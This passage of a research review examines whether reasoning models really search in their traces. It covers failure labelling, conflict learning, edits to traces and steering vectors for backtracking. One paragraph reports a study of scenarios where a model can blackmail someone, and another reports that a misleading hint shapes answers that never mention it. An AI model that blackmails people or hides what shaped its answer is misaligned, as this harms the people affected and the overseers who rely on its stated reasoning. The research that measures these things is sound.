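In one logic-grid trace, Qwen returns to an option it has ruled out, although the reason for rejecting it still holds. It first rules out house 1 for the person who likes cruises, because that person has carnations and house 1 has lilies. It then opens a new case and restates that house 1 has lilies. About 40 steps after the rejection, it lists house 1 among the places where the cruise lover might live.

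Another trace comes even closer to the test for conflict learning. Qwen supposes that Carol is in house 4, infers that Bob must be in house 5, and rejects the case because clue 5 says he isn't there. It next supposes that Carol is in house 6 and puts Bob in house 5 again, four steps after citing the clue. It checks the arrangement against a different clue, finds no problem and never corrects the mistake. Using clue 5 again would not have counted as conflict learning, because the puzzle supplies that constraint. But a model that fails to carry a constraint it was given from one branch to the next seems unlikely to do better with one it has worked out itself. Qwen made similar mistakes elsewhere. In about three-quarters of the infeasible derivations, the result broke a constraint that Qwen itself had fixed within the previous ten steps.

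Li and colleagues also ran the 1.7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 on some of the same problems. Derivation after pruning was the only failure that became less common with each increase in size. Its rate fell by about half from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and by roughly another fifth from 8 to 32 billion. The rate of branch abandonment hardly changed.

### What the repetition costs

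This repetition uses surprisingly few tokens. Re-derivation and derivation after pruning each take up about 1% of the total. Li and colleagues also checked whether repetition makes Qwen hit its token limit. They took 441 traces that had hit the limit on problems that Qwen finished, correctly or not, in another attempt. They estimated that only 2% of these traces would have finished if the tokens spent on repetition had been available for other work.

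Dead ends use far more tokens. On the logic grids, traces that hit the limit spent 58% of their tokens on steps from which no correct solution was reachable, compared with 25% for traces that finished. These figures exclude steps already labelled as failures. Most of the dead-end tokens went to new work, and only about 16% went to returning to a dead part of the tree. In 78% of these returns, Qwen had never rejected the part it went back to. Its main difficulty is recognizing that a branch is dead, and forgetting that it has already rejected one is a smaller problem.

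However, the estimate is a poor measure of the value of conflict learning. A learned constraint prevents repeated steps and also rules out branches that the model would otherwise enter for the first time. ARBOR counts those branches as ordinary dead ends.

### Checking the labels

Four researchers in language processing judged a sample of the flagged steps, along with steps flagged by simpler methods. In the table, precision is the share of a method's flagged steps that the researchers confirmed. Recall is the share of all confirmed steps that the method flagged, so it doesn't count failures that no method flagged.

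| Failure | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | ARBOR | 64% | 37% |
| | Repeated phrases | 49% | 31% |
| | Similarity between neighbouring passages | 62% | 45% |
| Leaving a workable branch or subgoal | ARBOR | 32% | 71% |
| | Switch words such as "alternatively" | 27% | 62% |
| Continuing after a correct answer | ARBOR | 77% | 87% |
| | Redundant text after the answer | 11% | 13% |
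| Unsupported deduction | ARBOR | 78% | 80% |
| | A model trained to score reasoning steps | 9% | 9% |
| | The model's confidence in its own words | 11% | 11% |

ARBOR is much better at finding unsupported deductions and searches that continue past the answer, but a simple measure of text similarity does about as well on repetition. This is partly because the experts had a broader view of repetition. One expert reviewed 45 steps that ARBOR had labelled as mere restatements and counted 21 as repetition. The re-derivation figures are therefore approximate. The experts judged all four kinds of repetition together, so there is no separate precision for derivation after pruning, the kind that matters most here.

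ARBOR can also be used to check what switch words indicate. In half of the steps where Qwen used one, it left a branch that was already dead, which was the right thing to do. Some developers penalize switch words to stop models from giving up too early, but this would also discourage them from leaving dead branches. Only about 3% of the steps with a switch word count as abandoning a workable branch or subgoal under ARBOR's stricter definition.

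Li and colleagues then tested how well the failures separate wrong traces from correct ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong trace gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With all counts divided by trace length, ARBOR's eleven rates reached 0.95 across the three tasks. Five simpler signals combined reached 0.91, and knowing only which task a trace came from gave 0.84.

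Results within single tasks were mixed. ARBOR led by 0.92 to 0.79 on the Game of 24, tied at 0.87 on planning, and trailed by 0.67 to 0.75 on the logic grids, where there were only 82 wrong answers. ARBOR's checks also use the correct solution, an advantage that nobody monitoring a model on an unsolved problem would have.

Some types of failure are harder to predict than others. In the Game of 24, the state of the tree over the preceding steps distinguished branch abandonments from comparable steps with an AUROC of 0.91. For derivation after pruning, the AUROC was 0.59, hardly better than guessing. On the grids it was 0.70, and the most reliable predictor was that Qwen had rejected nothing in the last ten steps.

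### How much a record of failures could save

In theory, a model that uses its failures well could save a great deal of work. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) compares independent attempts with successive attempts in the same trace. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, an independent attempt succeeds about once in a million tries.

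In their model of a trace, each failed attempt ends with a reflection that names one step as the mistake. The odds of taking that step again, from the same starting point, then fall by a fixed factor e^η. With η at 0.5, ten such reflections cut the odds about 150-fold. Wolf and colleagues proved that the number of attempts needed is then at most about

T ≈ nW·m + (nW ÷ pη) × log(1/γ) + (1/p²) × log(1/δ),

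leaving out constants and some smaller logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of steps in a solution and W the number of options at each step. The model may have to fail m times through the same first mistake before it can recognize it, and after that each reflection finds it with probability p. The chance of taking a correct next step from a correct start is at least γ, and δ is the accepted risk of failure. If p, m and the other parameters stay fixed, the number of attempts grows roughly in proportion to n × W instead of exponentially with n.

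How much a model learns from a failed attempt depends on whether it finds the first mistake, because rejecting that step rules out every path that begins the same way, not just the one it tried. Wolf and colleagues also proved that if a model reflecting on its attempts catches mistakes only in the second half of each one, its chance of a correct first step may not improve until it has made 2^(n/2) attempts, where n is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is 1,024 attempts.

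This theory explains avoiding rejected branches but not learning from conflicts, because a reflection changes the probability of a step only after the exact sequence of steps that preceded it. If the model rejects setting x to true after setting a and b to true, then changes b to false, it is as likely to set x to true as it was before the rejection. A reflection that goes straight back to a would avoid this problem. But identifying a as the mistake requires determining that no solution has a true, which for a logical formula is itself a satisfiability problem.

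The theorem therefore shifts much of the difficulty to reflection. Wolf and colleagues argue that spotting a mistake is easier than finding a solution, and they leave open how p and m depend on the problem. In their test, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had to find one wrong step in a chain of arithmetic or in the solution of an equation. It often found the step but sometimes pointed to a later one. An arithmetic error can be seen at the step where it occurs, but a guess that leads to a contradiction twelve steps later looks fine when the model makes it.

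The theory also assumes that the model never resumes work from a point it has already rejected. Wolf and colleagues checked this on failed attempts by three Qwen models, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, to solve AIME 2025 problems. The table gives the share of failed traces that repeatedly resumed from a rejected point.

| Parameters | Always choosing the likeliest token | Sampling among likely tokens |
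|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 83% | 48% |
| 7 billion | 52% | 38% |
| 14 billion | 44% | 28% |

The larger models loop less, which agrees with ARBOR's comparison of model sizes. More than a quarter of the 14-billion-parameter model's failed traces still break the assumption under the more favourable setting. These figures cover only failed traces, so they don't show that looping causes failure. In ARBOR's data, 33% of the correct logic-grid traces also went back to a dead part of the tree at least once, compared with 60% of the wrong ones and 85% of those that hit the token limit. Longer traces have more opportunities to go back.

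### Agents that can see their failures

Three studies of agents (models that act in an environment and see the results) suggest why a visible record does not always help. Researchers can change the record in these tasks and observe what the model does next, although the tasks are not written searches.

*LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on puzzle games played by clicking and dragging on a screen. In one game, the player removes boards by moving their screws into the few free holes available. A player who fills the last hole without freeing a board is stuck, but the game does not indicate this. The researchers restarted puzzles on which GPT-5.6-Sol had got stuck and let it try again with either no memory of the failed attempt, the full history, or a summary it had written itself.

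None of these retries solved the level, and 79% ended in exactly the same dead end as before. Models with the full history returned to that dead end at least as often as models with no history. Zhang and colleagues write that the agents remember what they tried but not why it failed, and the summaries help explain the repeated failures. All 24 attributed the failure to a missed click or to something the model had not seen, none mentioned that the holes had run out, and 15 recommended continuing the failed attempt.

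The missing lesson, that the last free hole must not be filled unless this releases a board, is a constraint that would prune other attempts. The model seems able to state it. In another experiment, GPT-5.6-Sol recovered from 8 of 24 dead boards without a hint, and in 7 of those cases it correctly explained that the holes were full. When the stronger GPT-6-Astra could also run code, it solved one of the hardest levels on its eighth attempt, after reaching the same dead end on each of the first five. A human player solved the level on the third attempt.

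Models also return to failed options because those options still look good to them. *Visible but Not Avoided* (Chen, Chen and Vong, 2026) had three open models improve a software agent by choosing from 40 changes. When the researchers showed them a list of mostly arbitrary rejected changes, the models almost never picked one. In their own optimization runs, however, between 28% and 63% of their valid proposals were changes they had already tested on the same version of the agent. In half of the runs they could see only the last eight results, so some of these failures had dropped out of view. The models had chosen the rejected changes themselves in these runs, and they still favoured them when the researchers removed the history. A sentence stating that certain changes had been tried and rejected lowered the rate of repetition by 16 percentage points compared with a neutral list of the same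 changes.

A model is in the same position when it writes a search trace. Most of the branches it has rejected are the ones it initially favored, and the features of the problem that led it to favor them are still there.

In very small models, the record of a failed attempt can make the model more likely to repeat it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters that call software tools. When the models had four possible calls, the probability of making the wrong one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the model had seen it fail. To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, and 83% of the effect remained. The models were mostly copying text in their context. Replacing the failed call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect, but telling the model not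 to repeat the call did not help. Deleting the failed attempt was worse still, because it put the model back in the situation that had produced the mistake.

The copying effect weakens as these models get bigger, so it may not be this strong in a large reasoning model. But it points to a difference between a trace and a solver's memory. A solver stores the clause it has learned and discards the failed assignment, while a trace keeps the whole failed attempt word for word and contains the lesson only if the model writes it down.

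### The missing test

None of these studies shows a model doing what a conflict-learning solver does, and none was designed to. ARBOR's prune operation closes one node and everything below it, so the tree has no dedicated way to record a constraint that applies to other branches. The remarks about contradictions that Hazra and colleagues found in DeepSeek-R1's traces do not show whether the model learns from conflicts. A limited search of papers from June 2025 onwards found no direct test of whether a reasoning model, without outside help, derives a constraint from a contradiction and then uses it to skip a different branch.

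Such a test would need problems with at least two guesses active at once. If a model makes a single guess, refutes it and concludes the opposite, it does exactly what DPLL would do, and all its later steps lie in the branch where that conclusion is true. The two methods differ only when some of the guesses had nothing to do with the conflict. This rarely happens on logic grids, where Qwen's traces are mostly one long chain of deductions with a handful of case splits. Researchers could create as many cases as they wanted using formulas with irrelevant pairs of variables, like b and c in the worked example.

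### Conflict learning built around a model

A program can also do the learning. In *CORE* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes one decision at a time while ordinary software keeps track of the search. When a decision fails, a checker tries to find a conflict core, a set of decisions that cannot occur together in any valid solution. The software stores the core, jumps back to the most recent decision in it and from then on skips any proposal that would complete the same set. These steps are classical conflict learning and backjumping, applied to a model's decisions.

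In a Game of 24 with 1, 3, 4 and 6, the model begins with 1 + 3 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 6, and reaches 14 after two more moves. Plain backtracking would change the last move next, but the checker tries every combination of 4, 4 and 6 and finds that none makes 24. The conflict core is therefore the first move alone, so the search jumps straight back to it. Starting with 3 ÷ 4 instead leads to 6 ÷ (1 − 3/4) = 24.

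The checker must prove that the core rules out every solution. One failed attempt doesn't prove this, since another continuation might have worked. If the checker can't find a proof, the software stores nothing and uses ordinary backtracking.

Song and colleagues first measured the benefit using a simple program in place of the language model. The program proposed colours for the points of a graph, where neighbouring points must have different colours. All three versions of the search received the same proposals in the same order and solved all 2,000 graphs. The table gives the median number of calls to the checker.

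| Points in the graph | Plain backtracking | Backjumping only | Backjumping and stored conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 32 | 31 | 31 |
| 24 | 95 | 70 | 69 |
| 30 | 223.5 | 147 | 134.5 |
| 36 | 267 | 189 | 173.5 |

Most of the saving comes from jumping back to the right place. Storing the conflicts saves about another 8% on the two larger sizes and nothing on the smallest, where the search ends before a conflict repeats. The hardest graphs benefit most. At 36 points, the *average* number of calls falls from 546 to 235.

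With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct making the proposals, CORE solved an average of 75.9% of problems across five sets of mathematics, puzzle, planning and programming tasks. Tree of Thoughts also uses software to run the search but does not learn from conflicts. It solved 72.5% and needed 18.6 checker calls per problem, compared with 10.9 for CORE. Song and colleagues then removed or weakened one part of CORE at a time.

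| Version | Problems solved | Checker calls | Decisions per core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 75.9% | 10.9 | 2.7 |
| Conflicts not stored | 73.8% | 12.7 | 2.7 |
| No backjumping | 72.9% | 15.4 | 2.8 |
| Cores that list every decision so far | 71.8% | 16.1 | 8.9 |
| Likely causes without proof | 74.9% | 14.3 | 3.4 |

The version that treats every decision so far as a cause of the conflict did worst. Its constraints are correct but almost never apply again, like "a, b and x cannot all be true" in the worked example. The version with unproven causes kept most of the gain in problems solved, although it needed more calls and could in principle steer the search away from a valid solution. That result is more encouraging for reasoning models, which have no checker to use while they write.

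CORE shows how much conflict learning helps a search in which a model makes the proposals. It does not show that the model could learn from conflicts on its own, because the software finds, stores and enforces them.

A better record of failures does not always lead to more solutions. In *Anatomy of a Sound Neural Reasoner*, Komissarov (2026) studied a small neural network built to solve Sudokus, which is not a language model. On a set of hard puzzles, the original version repeated wrong grids 74,864 times. Adding proper backtracking and a shared list of failed grids reduced this to 50, but the network solved exactly the same puzzles as before. It filled in nearly the whole grid in its first pass, and later search could not restore a correct digit that this pass had ruled out.

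## Whether the written search decides the answer

Komissarov's Sudoku network solved the same puzzles with or without proper backtracking. A reasoning model's written search might have as little influence on its answer. Researchers test this by changing the trace and checking whether the answer changes.

### Changing a trace and watching the answer

A language model chooses each token based on all the text so far, including its own trace. Researchers can therefore test whether the trace affects the answer by stopping the model partway, changing what it has written and letting it continue. They can delete or edit a passage, or resample it by having the model write it again, possibly differently. Models pick tokens partly at random, so researchers usually run many continuations of each version and compare how often each answer comes up. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*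 (2026) describes a version of the test that inserts a hint at the start of the trace and leaves the question unchanged, so any systematic change in the answers must come from the hint.

If the answer stays the same after a step is altered or deleted, the result is harder to interpret, because traces are repetitive. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) altered or deleted one step at a time and found no meaningful effect in the vast majority of cases. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since a model that loses an important step can often recover the answer from others.

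Models also usually recover from edits to their traces. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine open models on problems that all nine could solve, and inserted wrong steps, false facts or paragraphs from Wikipedia. The models usually still reached the right answer. Expressions of doubt became more common right after most edits and returned to their usual level within about five sentences. This recovery is poor evidence that the trace has no effect, because a model that really searches should also detect a false line and go back.

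A paraphrase that kept the meaning did the most consistent harm. It removed most of the expressions of doubt, the models continued in the same assured style, and seven of the nine wrote shorter traces. The comparison with the other edits is uneven, because the paraphrase rewrote the whole trace up to that point and the others changed only the latest step. Sensitivity to style is another way the models differ from classical algorithms, in which only the state of the search matters.

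Edited text may also be unlike anything the model would write. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measured how much this matters in scenarios where a model can blackmail someone. Inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns, either written by hand or copied from other traces, hardly changed the rate of blackmail. When they instead resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with the same meaning, the effects were much larger, and some of these sentences eliminated blackmail completely. A weak effect from a handwritten edit may therefore mean only that the model ignored a sentence it would not have written. After a deletion, the model may write the same idea again a few lines later, so Macar and colleagues keep resampling until the idea no longer reappears, and count the attempts.

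### Which sentences sway the answer

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied resampling to mathematics. They chose ten problems that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one wrong trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence S, the researchers ran 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it. From the second group they used only those in which the new sentence had a different meaning. The importance of S is then:

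importance(S) = D_KL[p(answer | S replaced) ‖ p(answer | S kept)]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all answers, where p is an answer's probability in the first distribution and q is its probability in the second. It is zero when the distributions are the same. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time when it keeps the sentence and 40% of the time when it replaces it, and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise. The sentence's importance is then 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38.

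Sentences that state a plan or express uncertainty (including backtracking) were more important on average than recalled facts and calculations. Calculations rank highest if researchers instead stop the model after each sentence and make it answer immediately. But the model would have written many of those calculations anyway, because they follow from an earlier plan.

In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It starts by multiplying five digits by four bits each, which gives 20. In sentence 13 it decides to convert the number to decimal instead, and its chance of reaching the right answer jumps. The conversion gives 419,430, which has 19 binary digits because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. If researchers made the model answer right after sentence 13, they would miss the sentence's importance, since the model hasn't calculated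 anything yet.

This is strong evidence that the trace affects the answer. The two sets of continuations differ only in their text, and the model computes its internal state from that text, so it cannot have fixed its answer beforehand. The result is weaker evidence of search, because in sentence 13 the model switches to another method and does not return to an earlier partial solution. Bogdan and colleagues also chose problems on which the model was undecided, where a single change of approach is most likely to affect the answer, and they call the work preliminary.

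A trace can also pass on an influence that it never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and collected 40 traces that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then placed the opening of each trace after the same question with the hint removed. The longer the opening, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The word "wait" was also 30% less common in traces written with a hint, so the hint may have worked partly by making the model less likely to reconsider. Something outside the written search can therefore affect where a trace backtracks.

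### Removing failed branches

In a depth-first search, a failed branch costs time but does not make the remaining branches any less likely to succeed. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, tested whether this holds for reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet converted each trace into a graph and marked the steps that belonged to abandoned attempts. The main measure is their share of the total:

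failed-step fraction = failed steps ÷ all steps

Feng and colleagues compared traces by the same model on the same question, so differences in question difficulty could not produce a correlation on their own. In all ten models, on both mathematics and science questions, traces with a lower failed-step fraction were more often correct. Trace length and the amount of checking predicted correctness less consistently. Choosing the trace with the lowest fraction from 64 attempts at each AIME 2025 problem raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points over choosing at random. Feng and colleagues call this causal evidence, but it shows only that the fraction predicts correctness.

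They also took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b, cut each one off after a failed branch, and had the model continue from that point eight times. They repeated this with the branch removed and with the branch replaced by a short summary. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer.

| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarized |
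|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that failed branches bias what a model does next, even after it has backtracked. That may be right, but cutting those branches would appear to help even if they did no harm, because all these traces ended in a wrong answer. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of success before a branch, and the branch raises this to 50% half the time and lowers it to 10% the other half. On average the branch makes no difference. But among the traces that end up wrong, the average chance just after the branch is only 24%, because most of them are ones where the branch lowered the chance. Cutting back to before the branch would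 therefore appear to gain six points. Making the same cuts in correct traces would show how much of the measured gain comes from studying only wrong ones.

The summaries most resemble what a solver keeps after a failure. For DeepSeek-R1, they worked almost as well as removing the branch. For the first failed branch in gpt-oss's traces, they hardly helped, so even a brief mention of that failure seems to have hurt the model's performance. In Beresnev and colleagues' Sudoku experiment, by contrast, notes about failed branches improved results, but those models had learned from traces that contained such notes.

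An experiment on training data also suggests that many steps in DeepSeek-R1's traces contribute little. Li and colleagues compared R1's traces with gpt-oss's as training material by deleting random steps from both and training models on what remained. Deleting steps from the gpt-oss traces made the trained models perform much worse, while deleting steps from the R1 traces reduced performance very little and improved it on some benchmarks.

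### Looking ahead in four-in-a-row

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* reports the most direct test of whether models use their written search. In the game it uses, two players take turns placing pieces on any empty cell of a 4×9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game is much less common online than chess or Go, so models are less likely to play from memory. The researchers ran a tournament of 27 models and collected 9,696 traces from the 14 that revealed their full reasoning.

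In the trees that GPT-5 extracted from the traces, depth 1 holds the moves the player considered making, depth 2 the opponent's replies, and so on. The list [[(2,4), [(1,3)], [(2,2)]], [(0,3)]] describes a player who considered two moves: row 2, column 4, with two replies, and row 0, column 3, with none. The researchers compared 140 of these trees with trees a person made from the same traces. The whole tree matched in 75% of cases and the maximum depth in 98.6%. GPT-5 found 97% of the moves at depth 1 and 84% at depth 4, but it added about as many moves as it missed, so it did not make the searches look shallower than they were.

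The searches were shallow, with an average maximum depth that ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 moves depending on the model and a mean of 1.78. Models with larger trees won more games, and gpt-oss-120b won more at its high-effort setting, which gave it more tokens for reasoning. The advantage came from considering more first moves rather than looking further ahead.

To find out how the players used their trees, the researchers tried to predict each move from the tree that preceded it. They scored every position s with a formula h(s), which rewards pieces near the centre and unblocked lines of two, three or four, and subtracts the opponent's. They then compared different rules for turning these scores into a value V for each candidate move. The full-tree rule is minimax, the standard method in game-playing programs:

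- V(s) = h(s) if the tree stops at s
- V(s) = the highest V among the next positions, if the player is to move
- V(s) = the lowest V among the next positions, if the opponent is to move

The myopic rule scores only the position right after the candidate move, so V(s) = h(s), and ignores everything deeper. The discount rule mixes the two. At each position with moves below it:

V(s) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × (highest or lowest V among the next positions)

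This rule is the same as the myopic rule when γ is 0 and the full-tree rule when γ is 1. Under each rule, the predicted probability of a move is its exp(V) divided by the sum of exp(V) over all candidate moves.

Suppose move A leads to a position worth 2, but the trace includes a reply that lowers its value to −3. Move B leads to a position worth 1, and the trace includes a reply that lowers its value to 0. The myopic rule selects A because 2 is greater than 1, while the full-tree rule selects B because 0 is greater than −3. The discount rule switches from A to B once γ exceeds 0.25.

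The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. Only the myopic rule was right on 1,236 turns, and only the full-tree rule was right on 512. The best value of γ was close to zero for every model. With a more general scoring formula, it was exactly zero for ten models and between 0.21 and 0.44 for the other three, which suggests that those three made some use of deeper positions.

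A rule that ignores deep positions can predict better than the full-tree rule because, once a trace includes a reply to a move, the full-tree rule replaces the score of the position right after that move with a deeper score. If the player judged the move by its immediate result, each replacement adds error. The trees are also incomplete. Minimax assumes that the listed replies include the opponent's best one, but a trace may include only one poor reply, or none.

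However, the myopic rule's formula includes the opponent's threats, so it can give a lower score to a move that leaves three of the opponent's pieces in an open line. A player that wrote "then they win" and rejected the move could therefore look myopic even though it had acted on the reply. The result is good evidence that models don't pass values up the tree as minimax does, but weaker evidence that they ignore replies altogether.

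The researchers then deleted parts of three models' traces. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph by the candidate move it belonged to and the depth of the moves it discussed. The table shows how often each model's move changed.

| Text removed | Branch of the chosen move | Largest branch of a rejected move |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision and whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
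| Same, but with depth-1 paragraphs restored | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| Same, but with depth-2 paragraphs restored too | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Removing only the final decision changed at most 2.1% of moves. The text about the chosen move clearly affects which move the model makes, but almost all of that effect comes from paragraphs that don't discuss the opponent's replies.

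Those paragraphs can include verdicts. If a player looks three moves ahead and then writes "so this move is strong", the verdict mentions only a depth-1 move, so it is restored with the other depth-1 paragraphs. The deletion therefore doesn't show whether the player ignored its lookahead or had already summed it up. The second explanation is less likely because the myopic rule makes better predictions, and a verdict based on minimax should follow the deeper scores. Deleting the whole branch also removes nearly every mention of the chosen move, and the player then had to move without thinking again. Some players may have switched because the remaining text discussed only other moves.

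The researchers offer several explanations for the short-sightedness. Transformers may struggle to combine values scattered over a long text. The models may have learned a different rule, such as reacting to obvious threats. Ignoring distant positions could also be sensible if a model often gets the board wrong several moves ahead. The study covers only one game and only models with readable traces. Its comparison with people is also rough, because the earlier research that found people looked four to six moves ahead inferred this from their moves, not from anything they wrote.

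### Training on traces from other problems

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University has made the strongest case that a trace's content may not matter. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 380 million parameters to find paths through 30×30 mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a written A* search and the correct path. For a second set of models, they shuffled the searches among the mazes, so that each maze and its correct path came with a search from a different maze.

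The models trained on shuffled searches did as well as the others or better. On the type of maze used in training, they solved 83.3%, compared with 79.9% for models trained on the correct searches and 10.0% for models trained on paths alone. On a second type of maze, they solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for models trained on the correct searches. When a program replayed the written searches, none of those from the shuffled models was valid for its maze, so these models must have found the paths some other way.

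Reinforcement learning did not reliably strengthen the link between search and answer. When the researchers rewarded the models trained on the right searches for correct paths, accuracy on the second type of maze rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths that followed a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the first type, that share stayed near 98%. *Position* (2025), a paper from the same group, suggests that traces help because they give a model a consistent pattern to fit, whatever they mean. Valmeekam and colleagues make the more modest claim that traces *need not* have a meaning people can read.

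Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) found clear limits to this effect in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, a follow-up by an overlapping group. They trained models with 124 million parameters on artificial school mathematics problems in which each quantity depends on others. A program can check every step. Always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time.

| Operations needed | Correct traces | Traces from other problems | No trace |
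|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 (as in training) | 100.0% | 81.7% | 87.6% |
| Exactly 15 | 98.8% | 19.9% | 24.7% |
| 20 (longer than in training) | 83.3% | 16.5% | 18.0% |

Here irrelevant traces did slightly worse than no trace. Their high average comes from short problems, which a model can solve without writing anything down. Only models trained on relevant traces did well on long problems. It is unclear why the maze results were so different, but they evidently do not hold for every task that needs many steps.

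A trace can be useful without being valid. Puduppully and colleagues also scrambled the opening sentences of the training traces by putting their words and numbers in random order. Scrambling a tenth of the sentences did not reduce accuracy, although no trace passed the check. Even the models trained only on correct traces became less reliable on longer problems. At 23 operations, 31.6% of their correct answers came with an invalid trace, usually because a step used the wrong quantity or the text no longer followed the required format.

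### Decoration or shallow search

The deletions in the four-in-a-row study and the resampling by Bogdan and colleagues are evidence that the written search affects the answer, since changing it should otherwise make no difference. The maze models are the strongest evidence against this, but they were trained to write searches unrelated to the problem, so they show only that a model can ignore its written search. A reasoning model that learned from relevant text is more like the models that Puduppully and colleagues trained on correct traces, which needed the content of the traces once problems got long.

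The evidence fits a real but shallow search better, in which the model lists some options, judges each mainly by its immediate result, and chooses based on those judgements. This would also explain why breadth helps more than depth. So far, however, the evidence for shallowness comes mostly from one board game, and games may encourage shallow search because a player can always make a reasonable-looking move after a quick glance at the board. In Countdown or 3-SAT, a promising first step is worth nothing until the model finds a complete solution, so the model cannot ignore the deeper parts of the search tree in the same way.

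DeepSeek-R1's failed attempt at a ten-variable formula would make a good test. R1 misread the clause ¬10 ∨ 5 ∨ 4 and abandoned the branch that contained the solution. A researcher could resample from that line until R1 reads the clause correctly, then let it continue. If the written search decides the answer, R1 should find the solution much more often. If R1 keeps concluding that no solution exists, its answer probably came from something other than the written search.

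## What happens inside the network when a model backtracks

If R1's answer did not come from its written search, it came from computation inside the network that never appears in the text. Researchers can record and interfere with that computation while a model reads and writes. Most studies have addressed the narrower question of what makes a model start to backtrack, not whether the computation contains the parts of an algorithm such as DPLL.

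### Reading and changing activations

As a transformer processes a token, it passes a list of numbers, called the token's activations, from layer to layer, and each layer adds to those numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary language model, the list has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is a pattern in which some of the numbers rise together while others fall.

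A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from the activations, such as whether the current partial solution is a dead end. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain that information, though the network may not use it.

Steering vectors test use. To get one for backtracking, researchers usually subtract one average from another:

v = (average activations where the model backtracks) − (average activations over all examples)

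They then add a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes, or subtract it, and watch what changes.

Researchers use sparse features to find directions without deciding in advance what to look for. They train a second, smaller network to rebuild each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and researchers guess its meaning from the passages where it is most active. A crosscoder builds one dictionary for two networks, which helps researchers see what the networks share.

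### A direction that sets off backtracking

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, computed steering vectors for three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which are ordinary models that DeepSeek trained on text written by R1. GPT-4o labelled the sentences in 500 traces with categories such as backtracking, uncertainty and testing an example. On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector made the models abandon their approach more often, and subtracting it made them do so less often.

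So a single direction can control the behaviour, at least as GPT-4o labels it. But the label covers any change of strategy, whether or not the model returns to an earlier partial solution. The direction also came partly from the backtracking sentences themselves, so it might encode little more than their wording.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, dealt with the wording problem by looking earlier in the trace. They studied the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, which had no reasoning training. Both models read the same traces, which the distilled model had written. The researchers recorded activations at layer 10, between 13 and 8 tokens before each point where the distilled model had backtracked. These tokens are usually at the start of the preceding sentence, before any "wait"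 has appeared. For each model, they averaged these activations and subtracted the overall average to get one vector.

The base model's vector was about as effective at making the distilled model backtrack as the distilled model's own vector. Neither vector had that effect on the base model. The two vectors point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Unrelated directions in a space this large would have a similarity close to 0.

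Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something relevant to backtracking, and that the later layers learned to respond to it during reasoning training. This would explain why the same vector causes backtracking in the reasoning model but not in the base model. However, they inferred this from the steering results and did not trace the path from layer 10 to the decision to backtrack. They also don't know what the direction represents.

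The researchers ruled out the simplest alternative, that the vector directly pushes the model towards the word "wait". A transformer's last step compares the final activations with a separate direction for each token in its vocabulary, so a vector along the direction for "wait" makes that word more likely in any context. The base model's layer-10 vector does not point significantly towards "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers do, and they are worse at causing backtracking. The later layers must still somehow turn the layer-10 signal into a word, though. The researchers also measured backtracking mainly by the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", which they found acceptable after comparing this measure with the judgements of GPT-4o and people.

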